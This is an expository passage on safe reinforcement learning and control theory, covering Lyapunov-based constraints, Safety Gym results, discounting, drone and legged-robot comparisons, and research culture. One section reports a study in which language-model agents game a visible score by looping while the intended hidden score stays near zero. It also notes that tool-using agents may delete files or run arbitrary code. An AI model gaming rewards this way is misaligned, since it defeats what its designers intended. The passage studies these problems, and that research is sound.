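Chow and colleagues took a different route to safety during training. They used functions that keep expected harm within a set limit, and called them Lyapunov functions after the engineers' main tool. They credit Perkins and Barto's 2002 work with the first use of Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning, where they served to guarantee stability.

The method starts from a baseline policy that already meets the limit. Suppose a robot is crossing a room and may hit at most 5 obstacles on average. The baseline policy hits 2 on average and takes 30 steps, so it leaves 3 hits to spare, or 0.1 per step. For each state, define

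L(s) = expected remaining hits + 0.1 × expected remaining steps

with both expectations calculated for the baseline policy. At the start, L is 2 + 3 = 5, exactly the limit. A new policy is acceptable if it satisfies one inequality at every state:

cost of this step + expected L at the next state ≤ L(s)

Suppose the robot is in a safe state with 1 expected hit and 20 expected steps remaining, so L is 3. It may take a shortcut to a place with 1.4 expected hits and 10 expected steps remaining, where L is 2.4, but not to one with 2.5 expected hits and 8 steps, where L is 3.3. Adding up the inequality over an episode shows that the expected number of hits cannot exceed the starting value of L, which is 5.

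Chow's method, like control theory, checks single steps to establish a fact about the whole future, but it bounds the expected cost rather than showing that the state reaches a target. An engineer's Lyapunov function is zero only at the target, so when it falls to zero, the state must have arrived there. Chow's function can be zero wherever the baseline policy is expected to incur no further cost. For example, suppose a plant's next state is 1.2s + a, only negative states incur a cost, and the policy applies no control (a = 0). From any positive state, L = 0 meets all of Chow's conditions and correctly certifies that the expected cost is within the limit, even though the plant is unstable and its state grows by a fifth at every step until the episode ends.

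This difference also explains why Chow and colleagues could construct their functions automatically, a task engineers find very hard. Expected remaining harm falls at each step by the harm just done, for the same reason that the cost-to-go falls by the cost of each step. It therefore always meets the inequality, and nobody has to show that it is positive away from a target.

Chow and colleagues' method keeps every later policy safe if the calculations are exact and the first policy is safe. Kleinman's method for linear plants likewise needs a stabilising controller to start from. Chow and colleagues tested their method on a simulated 25-by-25 grid with obstacles on 30 per cent of the squares. In the learning tests, they estimated L with neural networks and began with a random policy, so the guarantee no longer strictly applied. Still, once their programs found a safe policy, all the later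 ones were safe. The Lagrangian method often earned less reward and was more likely to break the limit during training, even after an extensive search to tune λ.

These algorithms did not extend easily to continuous actions such as motor forces. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) addressed that problem.

### Safety Gym

By 2019, researchers had several methods but tested them on different problems. Amodei and colleagues had suggested a shared set of test environments, with varied hazards that a careful agent could predict and avoid. OpenAI released such a set, *Safety Gym*, in November 2019, and Amodei was one of the three researchers who described it.

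In Safety Gym, a simulated robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a marked place. The robot is a point-like machine, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged walker called Doggo. Depending on the environment, it must stay out of danger areas and avoid fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes in every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe path. Each unsafe step is recorded as a cost of 1. Eighteen environments have safety constraints, and another nine have no hazards and are used to debug basic learning.

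Ray and colleagues tested two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with and without Lagrangian penalties. They also tested constrained policy optimisation. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, relative to unconstrained PPO.

| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit after training | Rate of unsafe steps during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
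| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The method with a theorem about safety during training did worse on safety than the simple penalties, which had no such theorem. This contradicted the 2017 results. Joshua Achiam, a lead author of both papers, and his colleagues blamed approximation errors and inferred that the new environments were harder than the old ones.

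The Lagrangian methods gave up most of the reward in exchange. Unconstrained PPO learned to control the Doggo walker, but the Lagrangian methods earned at most 5 per cent as much reward with it.

None of these agents explored safely in the sense of the 2016 agenda. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, so an agent that averaged 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode would have taken 250,000 unsafe steps during training. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that algorithms of this type have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. They suggested that agents with a memory or a model of their surroundings might do better.

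### Results in 2025 and 2026

Safety Gym's main successor is Safety-Gymnasium, which appeared in 2023. In June 2026 Tomilin and colleagues released CRAX, which runs 25 to 180 times as fast at its peak because it simulates thousands of robots in parallel on a graphics processor. They trained each method for 500 million steps on eight tasks at three difficulty levels and kept the limit of 25. The winner at each level of each task was the method that earned the most reward while staying within the limit.

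| Method | How it handles the limit | Task levels within the limit | Task levels won |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | subtracts cost from reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPOLag | adjusts a Lagrangian penalty | 96% | 2 |
| PPOPID | adjusts the penalty with a PID controller | 79% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | shows the agent its remaining safety budget | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | raises a penalty when the policy breaks the limit | 71% | 8 |
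| FOCOPS | restricts each update to a trust region | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |

As in 2019, the plain Lagrangian method was the most reliable at meeting the limit but earned little reward. The rankings of the other methods change easily. Changing one general PPO setting unrelated to safety raised three methods' rewards on a box-pushing task from about 30 to 81, putting them ahead of FOCOPS. Tomilin and colleagues also found that the uncertainty in a final score was about 40 per cent of its average with only three training runs, the number Ray and colleagues used for each environment.

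On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy from camera images, even though learning from images made deep reinforcement learning famous. Unconstrained PPO also failed on those five, so the constraints were not the main obstacle there.

Results under a zero limit better indicate how these methods would handle serious hazards. Wagner and colleagues require each update to achieve a fixed fraction, usually 75 per cent, of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region. The rest of the update can improve reward, so the agent keeps learning its task even while it is unsafe. With this method, 98 to 100 per cent of episodes had no violation on Safety-Gymnasium's easier tasks, compared with 66 to 79 per cent on the harder pushing and goal-reaching tasks. Constrained policy optimisation reached 93 per cent on one of the harder tasks but earned a negative reward.

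An engineer would not accept a controller that entered the forbidden region in a fifth to a third of its runs. Wagner and colleagues recommend that anyone deploying such a policy add other safeguards. They leave safe exploration out of scope because they assume training happens in a simulator or another setting where violations do no harm.

Other recent work is more encouraging. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) report higher rewards and tighter adherence to limits from a small change to PPO. In the 2025 work on safety filtering, filters greatly reduced or eliminated violations during training on Safety-Gymnasium, and agents performed at least as well as those trained with constrained methods. The filter descends from the helicopter's hard-coded override, and it addresses the 2016 problem of safe exploration more directly than the penalties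 do.

*SafeDojo* (2026) uses reward and cost to train robot models that take camera images and written instructions. The robot practises inside a learned video model that predicts the results of its actions, so its mistakes there harm nothing. In simulated tests, the rate of safe successes was about 8 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. The method also had the best average results on five tasks with a real robot arm.

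### From accidents to wrong objectives

Even in 2019, many AI safety researchers doubted that constraints addressed the main problem. As Ray and colleagues describe the objection, researchers concerned with advanced AI worried most about *alignment*, meaning whether an agent behaves as its user intends. A badly written cost function can produce unsafe behaviour just as a badly written reward function can, so on this view constrained reinforcement learning only moves the alignment problem from the reward function to the cost function.

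Safety Gym illustrates the objection. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues used a vase to explain side effects: a designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but cannot anticipate every other object it might damage. Safety Gym's robots avoid vases because its designers included them in the constraints.

Ray and colleagues replied that people could teach an agent its cost function, just as they could its reward function. They also expected prohibitions to transfer well between tasks. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the two functions separate, but they presented it as a conjecture and did not test it.

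By then, much of the field was already trying to learn objectives from people. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and others, including researchers at DeepMind, published a method in which people compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. A *reward model* gives each clip a score, r, and training adjusts the scores so that they predict the choices:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

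If A scores 2 points more than B, the model predicts that people will choose A about 88 per cent of the time. The agent then learns to earn high scores through ordinary reinforcement learning. Nobody has to write a formula for good behaviour. This made the method attractive for language models, because no one has a formula for a helpful answer.

The rise of language models also made safe exploration seem less urgent. Ray and colleagues had expected simulators to prove inadequate and training to move into the real world, where mistakes would matter. A chatbot in training, however, can produce thousands of bad answers that reach only a rater or a scoring program. The greater danger is that it will learn the wrong behavior from its scores and continue it with users. There was also less existing research on wrong objectives. The 2016 agenda had described safe exploration as arguably the most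 studied of its problems, and had found less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows how the two problems can combine. It uses small grid puzzles that DeepMind researchers published in 2017, in which the agent sees one score and a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. In one puzzle, language model agents learned to collect about 22 points by repeating a loop, but their hidden score ended near zero. Completing laps as intended would have earned a hidden score of about 50.

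In another puzzle, the agents never discovered the safe route, although it was easy to follow. They already understood the grid well enough to head straight for the nearest reward, so they hardly explored. Larger models did no better. The 2016 agenda had described the opposite problem, in which agents try too many dangerous things.

The original worry returned when language models began to use tools. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a tool-using agent may try to delete files, run arbitrary code or make irreversible requests to other systems during training. Practitioners deal with this mainly by isolating the agent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, says an agent that operates websites must learn on a copy of the site, never on the live one. For agents already in use, the guide recommends limiting what they can reach and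 how fast they can act, requiring human approval for irreversible actions, and logging everything they do.

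## Whose assumptions can be relied on

Most deep reinforcement learning relies on having a place where failure does no harm, such as a simulator or a copy of a website. Adaptive control engineers often have no such place, so they rely on equations they believe describe the plant.

### What each side takes for granted

| Assumption | Adaptive control and ADP | Deep reinforcement learning | Can designers check it before deployment? | What happens if it fails |
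|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model structure | The form of the equations, and which way each action pushes the state | The next state depends only on the current state and action | Partly, by experiment, but fast effects can escape notice | Settings drift or the loop becomes unstable; a learned policy misreads its situation |
| State measurement | Sensors give the state, or an estimator recovers it with small errors | Observations, sometimes with memory, contain enough to act on | Yes for ordinary sensors, much less for cameras read by neural networks | The controller acts on a false state |
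| Initial safe controller | Most ADP methods need one; adaptive control does not | Usually none, since training starts from random actions | Yes, near a known operating point | Policy iteration can settle on an unstable controller |
| Excitation | ADP needs it; adaptive control needs it only to find the true parameters | The program must try enough states and actions | Only from data already collected | Wrong parameters, or a policy in a state it never practised |
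| Resets | None | Thousands or millions of fresh starts | Yes | One failure ends the training |
| Simulator | Useful for tests, but no part of the proof | Usual for robots | Only for behaviour that someone has tried on hardware | The policy works in simulation and fails outside it |
| Tolerance for failure in training | None | High | Yes | Damage or injury |
| Stationarity | Unknown parameters stay constant or change slowly | The plant in use resembles the plant in training | No | An adaptive controller has to adapt again; a fixed policy stays wrong |
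| Known reward | A reference model or a cost function | A reward function | Only by watching the result | The system does the wrong thing well |

The assumptions that training can be reset and that failures are tolerable are easy to check because they concern how training is set up. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, trained a policy for Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot in a simulator that started a new attempt whenever the robot's body or legs (apart from the feet) touched the ground. Everyone involved with a refinery knows that it has no such reset.

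Some assumptions about the plant are easy to check too. Model-reference adaptive control requires the designer to know which way the action pushes the state. If the designer of the one-state example had the sign wrong, the learning rule would raise k when it should lower it, and the state would grow faster and faster. A small test push would reveal the mistake. The fast vibrations and lags that Rohrs used against the theorems of 1980 are much harder to rule out, because an engineer can only test frequencies that the equipment can produce and measure.

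Deep reinforcement learning usually depends on a model too, even though its most popular algorithms are called "model-free". A program that trains in a simulator learns from whatever equations the simulator contains. Vernade and colleagues point out that the simulator then acts as a model that supplies data on request. The adaptive control engineer's model has to be simple enough for a proof, whereas a simulator can include foot contacts, delays and anything else that someone can program.

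Miller and colleagues' work on Spot shows how much checking a good simulator can need. They measured the communication delay and modelled the limits of the knee motors. They then ran a first policy on the real robot through four sequences of commands, five times each, and adjusted eight friction and motor parameters until the simulated movements had similar statistics to the real ones. Engineers call this system identification. They trained the final policy only after these steps. The process required a first policy good enough to run on the robot before the simulator had been corrected.

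Both sides have trouble measuring the state. Predictive controllers for legged robots depend heavily on accurate estimates of the robot's position, which limits their use outdoors and over long distances, according to *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025). Engineers traditionally estimate hidden states from a model, while reinforcement learning researchers often give the policy a memory of past observations and let it learn which ones matter. Vernade and colleagues note that this often works well even though the general problem is provably intractable.

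A stability proof for a car is of limited use if the car's vision system can mistake a lorry for the sky. Most control theory assumes that measurement errors follow a bell curve or stay within a known bound. Recht (2020), in *What We've Learned to Control*, observes that the errors of machine-learning systems do neither, and that proving a bound by standard methods would require sampling almost every possible scene in advance.

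### How discounting can remove stability

Both sides ask the designer to supply an objective, but reinforcement learning researchers usually apply a discount factor γ below 1 to future costs. Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019), in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again*, explain that this keeps the total cost finite over an infinite horizon whenever the cost of each step is bounded, which greatly simplifies the analysis.

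Return to the plant whose next state is 1.2s + a, with a cost of s² + 10a² per step. With γ = 0.5, the Bellman equation becomes

ps² = minimum over a of [ s² + 10a² + 0.5p(1.2s + a)² ]

The same algebra as before gives p² + 4.6p − 20 = 0, so p ≈ 2.73 and the best policy is about a = −0.144s. The next state is then 1.056s, so under the optimal controller the state grows by about 5.6 per cent at every step, and a starting error of 10 exceeds 150 after 50 steps.

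| Policy | State after one step | Total cost, undiscounted | Total cost, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = −0.488s | 0.712s | 6.86s² | 4.53s² |
| a = −0.144s | 1.056s | infinite | 2.73s² |
| a = 0 | 1.2s | infinite | 3.57s² |

Under the discounted score, even doing nothing scores better than the controller that stabilises the plant. Under the discounted optimum, the penalty rises by about 11 per cent from one step to the next, but its weight halves, so the growing error has little effect on the score. The program has solved the discounted problem, but the value function it learned is no longer a Lyapunov function.

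Few researchers use a discount factor as low as 0.5. For this plant, any factor above about 0.59 makes the optimal policy stabilizing, and at the more common value of 0.99 the next state is 0.718s, almost the same as without discounting. But the threshold depends on the plant and the weight on control effort. Suppose a controller acts 500 times a second on a plant whose state grows by 0.5 per cent per step, and the objective weights squared effort 100,000 times as heavily as squared error. The state doubles in 0.28 seconds without control, and it still doubles under the optimal policy for γ = 0.99, though it takes 0.74 seconds.

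A designer who knows the plant can calculate the threshold, but one who chose reinforcement learning because the plant is unknown has to rely on testing. Matni and colleagues say that minimising the long-run average cost is often more appropriate when stability matters, though it makes the analysis harder.

### Estimating a model and trusting it

The linear quadratic regulator also offers a clean test of indirect methods, which estimate a model first, against direct ones such as Q-learning.

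Recht's group spent years on this comparison. They found that, with enough data, the best approach is to estimate the model and then use it as if it were exactly right. Engineers call this *certainty equivalence*, and Recht writes that they have used it to fly satellites since the mid-1960s. The example plant, with no discounting, shows why it works so well:

| Estimate of the true 1.2 | Resulting policy | Extra cost compared with the optimum |
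|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | a = −0.551s | 1.7% |
| 1.3 | a = −0.616s | 6.1% |
| 1.4 | a = −0.748s | 20.9% |
| 0.9 | a = −0.194s | infinite |

Halving the error from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the extra cost to little more than a quarter of what it was. The cost changes slowly near the optimum, so small errors add little to it. But an estimate of 0.9 makes the plant look stable when it isn't, and the resulting controller is too weak to stabilize it.

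Matni and colleagues' survey describes how quickly such methods learn. The usual measure is *regret*, the extra cost that a learning controller accumulates over T steps compared with one that knew the plant from the start. With the best general methods, regret grows in proportion to √T, so quadrupling the number of steps doubles the total and halves the average per step. One early method achieved this rate by acting on the most favourable model that fitted the data, but that model was hard to compute. Certainty equivalence achieves the same rate, provided its first estimates are accurate enough. The last row of the table shows what this condition excludes.

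Model-free methods can need more data than model-based ones. Matni and colleagues cite a family of linear plants for which two standard model-free approaches need more data than certainty equivalence, by a factor of at least the number of state variables. They also cite a proof that a form of random search finds the optimal controller, but the proof assumes a stabilising controller to start from, so the method still requires prior knowledge.

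This is strong evidence for the engineers' approach on the problem where that approach should do best. The plant is linear, so the model has the right form and only its parameters are unknown. Recht concedes that the theorem only confirmed fifty years of practice and brought nobody closer to solving new problems in robotics.

Recht's evidence on robots came from demonstrations. DeepMind had used deep reinforcement learning to teach a robot to catch a ball in a cup, with two cameras, a cup the size of a wastepaper basket and three days of training on the robot. Francesco Borrelli's group did the same task with the ordinary toy, one camera, Newtonian physics and model predictive control. Recht found the difference stark and could not see why anyone would rely entirely on deep reinforcement learning. But the two groups had different robots and aims, and later experiments on faster machines favored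 reinforcement learning.

### Racing drones

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning with two leading optimal control methods on a drone that had to fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. The first, trajectory tracking, takes hours to compute the fastest possible flight, then uses predictive control to follow it. The second, contouring control, follows a path through the gates but chooses its speed along the way.

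All three controllers used the same simple model of the drone. The reinforcement learning program trained in a simulator that was built on that model and varied thrust and drag at random between attempts. This technique, *domain randomisation*, is meant to produce a policy that works on every plausible version of the drone, including the real one. Song and colleagues then tested the controllers on the simple model, on a more realistic simulation and on a physical drone.

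| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Physical drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was the fastest when the model was right, but crashed immediately after launch when the model was wrong. The fastest trajectory uses all the available thrust, so it leaves none for corrections.

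Song and colleagues tested whether better optimisation explains reinforcement learning's advantage by giving it the same objective as the predictive controller, which was to stay close to the planned trajectory. Reinforcement learning followed the trajectory less accurately than predictive control, and both failed in the realistic simulation. The researchers then trained a policy, without domain randomisation, on reinforcement learning's usual objective, which rewards the drone for progress towards the next gate and penalises fast rotation and collisions. That policy passed every gate in the realistic simulation.

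The learned policy's advantage therefore came from its objective. Optimal control methods could not optimise progress through the gates directly and in real time, so engineers had the drone follow a precomputed trajectory instead. If the battery voltage drops and the drone falls behind, a tracking controller may cut a corner to catch up and crash into the gate, whereas a policy trained to maximise progress has no schedule to catch up with. The engineers' weakest assumption in this case was that a trajectory computed from the model would be worth following on the real drone.

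The engineers could make their methods reliable by slowing down. An earlier team had completed every run on the same track, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds, by tracking a trajectory that used less thrust. Another team averaged 5.8 seconds after an expert tuned contouring control at the track. For a delivery drone, a controller that takes 6.12 seconds and always finishes is better than one that takes 5.35 and fails in 15 per cent of runs. Song and colleagues later flew a learned policy on a more powerful drone for 15 laps without a failure, reaching 108 kilometres an hour, and their system beat three champion human pilots.

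Those flights used a motion-capture system that gave the drone its almost exact position. *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*, Zhang Jiaxin's 2026 report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes MonoRace, a newer system that doesn't need motion capture. Researchers at Delft University of Technology built it to fly with one forward-facing camera and motion sensors. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second.

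At a 2025 race in Abu Dhabi, using the organisers' drones and track, MonoRace reached 100 kilometres an hour and beat every other autonomous team and three human former world champions. DeGeurin (2026) also reported the victory in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*. MonoRace's learned part takes over control, but the system still uses a model of the drone to estimate its position from the camera and sensors, so some of the state estimation relies on established engineering.

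### Comparisons on equal terms

Beating human pilots does not show that learning outperforms control theory, and comparisons between the two are easy to bias by accident. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, examined earlier tests of drones that had to follow a moving target. In the four tests that compared the two kinds of controller directly, researchers had optimised the learned controller for an explicit objective but had not done the same for the one based on control theory. Engineers often tune a controller by hand while the drone hovers, then use the same settings for everything else.

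Kunapuli and colleagues repeated the comparison in simulation. The learned policy was a neural network with about 138,000 adjustable numbers, or about 276,000 including the critic, which is used only in training. They compared it with a *geometric controller*, which consists of two nested feedback loops derived from the physics of flight and has eight settings. This time, both had the same objective, practice flights and advance information about the target's path.

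| Result | Learned policy | Geometric controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, plain drone (maximum 15) | 14.2 | 13.4 |
| Average reward, drone with a fixed arm | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| Balls caught with 0.79 seconds' warning | 65% | 30% |
| Balls caught with 1.99 seconds' warning | 99% | 97% |

The learned policy recovered faster from a large initial error, but the geometric controller eventually got closer to the target. Most of the gap reported in earlier papers disappeared, although a clear advantage remained when the drone had to move very quickly.

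Many simulators leave out the limits of real motors and the time they take to change speed. In another test, relevant to the simulator assumption, Kunapuli and colleagues prepared each controller with and without these effects, then tested all of them with the effects present. The geometric controller scored about the same either way, 12.7 when prepared without them and 12.6 with them. The learned policy scored 13.1 when trained with them but only 2.9 when trained without. They suspect that the policy trained without them had learned to switch abruptly between extreme commands, which real motors cannot follow.

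Motor lag is the kind of fast, neglected effect that Rohrs had used to argue against adaptive control, and learned policies are clearly vulnerable to it too. Song and colleagues' policy worked despite a different mismatch, mainly in the aerodynamics, so calling a policy "robust to modelling error" means little without specifying the error.

The learned policy outscored the geometric controller, 13.6 to 12.2, when the drone's mass, inertia and thrust varied by up to 20 per cent. But the geometric controller had fixed settings. An unknown mass is a standard problem for adaptive control, and neither Kunapuli and colleagues nor Song and colleagues included an adaptive controller with a stability proof. Their results therefore provide little evidence about adaptive control with stability proofs, the tradition mainly at issue in this dispute.

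### Legged robots

Walking is hard for model-based methods because the equations change whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground, and the controller has to decide when that should happen. Miller and colleagues' policy ran the robot Spot at over 5.2 metres a second, more than three times the top speed of its default controller, and coped with slippery floors and pushes. But the default controller is a commercial product for general use, and nobody had tuned it for maximum speed.

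Earlier, in *Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2023), Miller, Fahmi and colleagues trained a policy for the smaller Mini-Cheetah robot to imitate movements that an optimal controller had computed. The policy was less sensitive than model-based controllers to errors in the model and in the estimated state, and in some cases outperformed them. The engineers' model was still useful for producing good examples for the policy to imitate.

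Control methods have improved too. *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025) reports that a standard predictive control algorithm using an off-the-shelf physics simulator can make a real four-legged robot walk on two legs and control a full-sized humanoid in real time. The controller runs the simulator while the robot moves, whereas a reinforcement learning program normally uses one only beforehand.

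*Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) argues that domain randomisation makes a policy too cautious on the actual robot because the policy must work on every plausible one. Its alternative is to learn the disturbances during operation and pass them to a predictive controller. The objection has some merit, but Kunapuli and colleagues found almost no such penalty in their drone tests. When tested with 20 per cent variation, policies trained with 20 or 40 per cent variation scored slightly higher than one trained with none.

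### Layered designs

A policy that stops learning after training relies on the plant staying the same. Adaptive control makes a weaker assumption. In the one-state example, the ideal setting is 3 because the plant's unknown number is 1. If that number suddenly becomes 2, the ideal setting becomes 4, and the Lyapunov function jumps and then starts falling again. The proof covers occasional changes like this, but not rapid, continual ones.

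*Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues, 2021) combines adaptive control with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning first trains a policy in a simulator of an idealised plant, the reference system. In operation, the learned policy runs in the outer loop, while an adaptive inner loop makes the real plant behave like the reference system.

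A simplified version works for the plant x' = ax + u. Suppose that the simulator has a = 1 and the program learns the optimal controller from the ADP example, u = −2.414x, so the simulated state obeys x' = −1.414x. The real plant has a = 3. Under the learned policy alone it obeys x' = 0.586x, and the state grows. The inner loop adds a correction:

u = −2.414x − kx, with k' = Γex

Here e is the difference between the real state and the simulated one. The ideal k is 2, and e obeys e' = −1.414e − (k − 2)x. This has the same form as the error equation for model-reference adaptive control, so the same Lyapunov argument shows that e goes to zero. The simulator's value of a was badly wrong, but the inner loop could correct this kind of error.

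Annaswamy and colleagues prove that, for certain nonlinear plants, all signals stay bounded from any starting condition. When the actuators have limits, the guarantee covers only starting conditions within a bounded region. In simulated landings of a drone on a moving platform, their method clearly outperformed the learned policy alone.

The designer now needs both sets of assumptions to hold. The state must be measurable, and the action must be able to cancel the nonlinear effects. There must also be a simulator, and for one class of plants the learned policy must already stabilise the reference system locally. To get such a policy, Annaswamy and colleagues rely on a reinforcement learning method that starts from a stable controller and builds Lyapunov constraints into its training. But the simulator no longer has to be accurate in every respect, only in those that the inner loop cannot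 correct.

Vernade and colleagues tried a similar division of labour on the simulated Half-Cheetah. They trained the policy for a million steps, then froze it and ran it for another million. After the first 200,000 steps of the second run, they halved the friction in all six joints, as lubrication might. When the policy controlled the joints directly, the robot slowed drastically. Adding a low-level controller with fixed settings helped only a little, but an adaptive one restored most of the robot's performance.

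To make this work, Vernade and colleagues reset the reference model to the robot's actual state at every step, which they acknowledge gives up the theoretical guarantees. They did this because the robot's feet hit the ground in ways that no linear reference model can reproduce, which made the tracking error too large to be informative. They also used a very small learning rate to prevent instability, confined one setting to a narrow range, and adapted only the setting that compensates for friction.

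That last choice matters because the researchers knew that friction would change. The experiment shows that an inner loop can repair a kind of fault its designers anticipated. A heavier leg or a weaker motor would have been a harder test. The researchers also did not compare their design with letting the policy continue to learn, and they say they do not mean to present it as the only solution.

Other layered designs use predictive control at the lower level. *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) reports that one such system moved from simulation to real robots weighing 50 to 120 kilograms without domain randomisation or further tuning. The robots developed irregular stepping patterns that adapted to the situation, though the tests were on flat ground.

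### What would settle the matter

The evidence so far favours different approaches for different systems. A designer who knows the form of the equations and lacks only a few parameters should estimate those parameters. For a drone at the limit of its thrust or a robot with complicated foot contacts, a learned policy trained in a good simulator now often does better. El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, notes that verification requires a model accurate enough to support the guarantee, and that many complex systems have no such model.

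A decisive experiment would test adaptive control, ADP, deep reinforcement learning and a layered design on the same physical machine. Under Kunapuli and colleagues' rules, every team would get the same objective, data and advance information. Somebody outside the teams would then change the machine without warning, by adding weight, slowing a motor or fitting an old battery. The organisers would count every crash, including those in training, because an engineer with one aircraft can't use a method that needs a thousand crashes to learn.

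The number of trials would also have to be much larger. If Song and colleagues' 15 successful laps were independent, they would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Recht mentions failure rates of about one in a billion as the standard for reliable autonomy. Nobody can fly enough laps to demonstrate a rate that low, so engineers of such systems have to rely on arguments about the plant as well as tests.

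Before the changes, each team should state which assumptions it has checked, how it checked them, and which failures it expects. If the adaptive controllers failed only where their designers had warned that the model might be wrong, that would support the engineers' claim that their assumptions are explicit enough to rely on. If the controllers failed where their designers had given no warning, while the learned policies kept working, the safety proofs would have given less protection than training in varied simulations.

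## Proofs, benchmarks and institutions

Both communities have the machines and methods for such an experiment, but few groups run one. One cultural explanation is that engineers and machine-learning researchers respect different kinds of evidence, and their careers depend on different journals, conferences and employers. Culture is probably not the whole reason for the separation, because researchers and US funders have been trying shared conferences and research funding since the late 2010s, and these should have ended a purely cultural divide.

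### Certificates and benchmarks

Vernade and colleagues give the fullest recent version of the cultural explanation. Reinforcement learning developed mostly in computer science and in simulators, so researchers judged algorithms by how fast they learned and how little data they needed. Control theory developed around physical plants, where optimality is "often a luxury". Engineers cared first about stability, safety and robustness, and about practical matters such as whether a controller could compute its next action in time.

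By this account, the two settings produced different ideas of a good paper. In control, a valuable contribution usually needs a certificate, a mathematical guarantee about the running system. Engineers have traditionally derived certificates by hand and have only recently come to widely accept computer-generated ones. In reinforcement learning, a paper succeeds if its method scores well on a standard benchmark or solves a task too complex for classical methods. Many reinforcement learning researchers also accept what Sutton in 2019 called the "bitter lesson", that general methods with enough computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. They therefore have little reason to study a controller designed around one system's equations.

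Some habits in both fields fit this account. Vernade and colleagues say that the most popular deep reinforcement learning algorithms have no guarantee of convergence, and that one of their basic learning steps can diverge when a neural network represents the value function. Sounder versions exist, but few researchers use them. ADP has the opposite weakness. The four algorithms that failed on Wallace and Si's pole and cart all had stability theorems.

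The difference between working with simulators and working with physical plants may explain how the two fields' standards arose, but something else must explain why they have lasted. Miller and colleagues used learned policies on a physical robot, and Song and colleagues used them on physical drones, but neither group provided stability proofs. Wallace and Si tested their hypersonic controller only in simulation, yet they wanted a theorem about it. Researchers seem to keep the standards of the field that trained them even when they work in the other field's usual setting.

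### Performance and stability

Reinforcement learning has many proofs too, including Watkins's convergence theorem for Q-learning, but most don't concern the plant's stability. *Reinforcement learning for control* (Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues, 2018), a survey written for control engineers, calls this a "fundamental philosophical difference". AI researchers take the reward as given, whatever it represents, and try to maximise it. Control engineers choose a cost mainly to express the requirement that the plant be stable, although there are exceptions, such as a form of predictive control that minimises a real economic cost.

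The two groups therefore want different things from a learning algorithm. AI researchers want to know whether it ends up near the best policy and how quickly, while engineers also want a limit on how far the plant can stray as the algorithm learns. Buşoniu and colleagues say that AI researchers can sometimes ignore this limit because their applications, such as board games, are harmless, and that they rely on rules of thumb when working with robots.

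Even the word "stability" causes confusion, because AI researchers often use it to mean that the learning process settles down. In the discounted problem above, a learning program's estimates can settle on the best policy, and an AI researcher might call this stable learning. But the state grows under that policy, so an engineer would call the result unstable. Buşoniu and colleagues use "convergence" for the first meaning to distinguish the two.

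The difference also affects the mathematics. AI researchers often assume that rewards are bounded. Suppose the penalty at each step is s², capped at 100, and the discount factor is 0.99. A policy that lets the state grow forever has a total discounted penalty of at most 10,000, and a state of a million is penalized no more than a state of 10. Engineers usually leave the penalty unbounded so that it keeps growing if the plant's state does.

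Buşoniu and colleagues describe ADP as the branch of the subject devoted to stability, but they still considered stable reinforcement learning "effectively an open area". ADP's firm guarantees for linear problems came from older work that assumed a perfect model and did the calculations in advance. They did not cover the plant's behaviour while a program was still learning. This weakens the purely cultural explanation, because a machine-learning researcher looking in 2018 for a ready-made stability theorem for a deep network that learns in operation would have found very little.

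Researchers who value proof can still want different theorems. Matni and colleagues note that before the 2000s, with few exceptions, adaptive control theorists proved what happens in the long run, for example that an error eventually goes to zero. Learning theorists want to know how large the error will probably be after a given number of measurements. This requires high-dimensional statistics, which was less familiar to control engineers. Matni and colleagues attribute the different tools and aims to the lack of contact between the communities, so the separation may have caused some of the differences that now help maintain it.

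### How ideas travel

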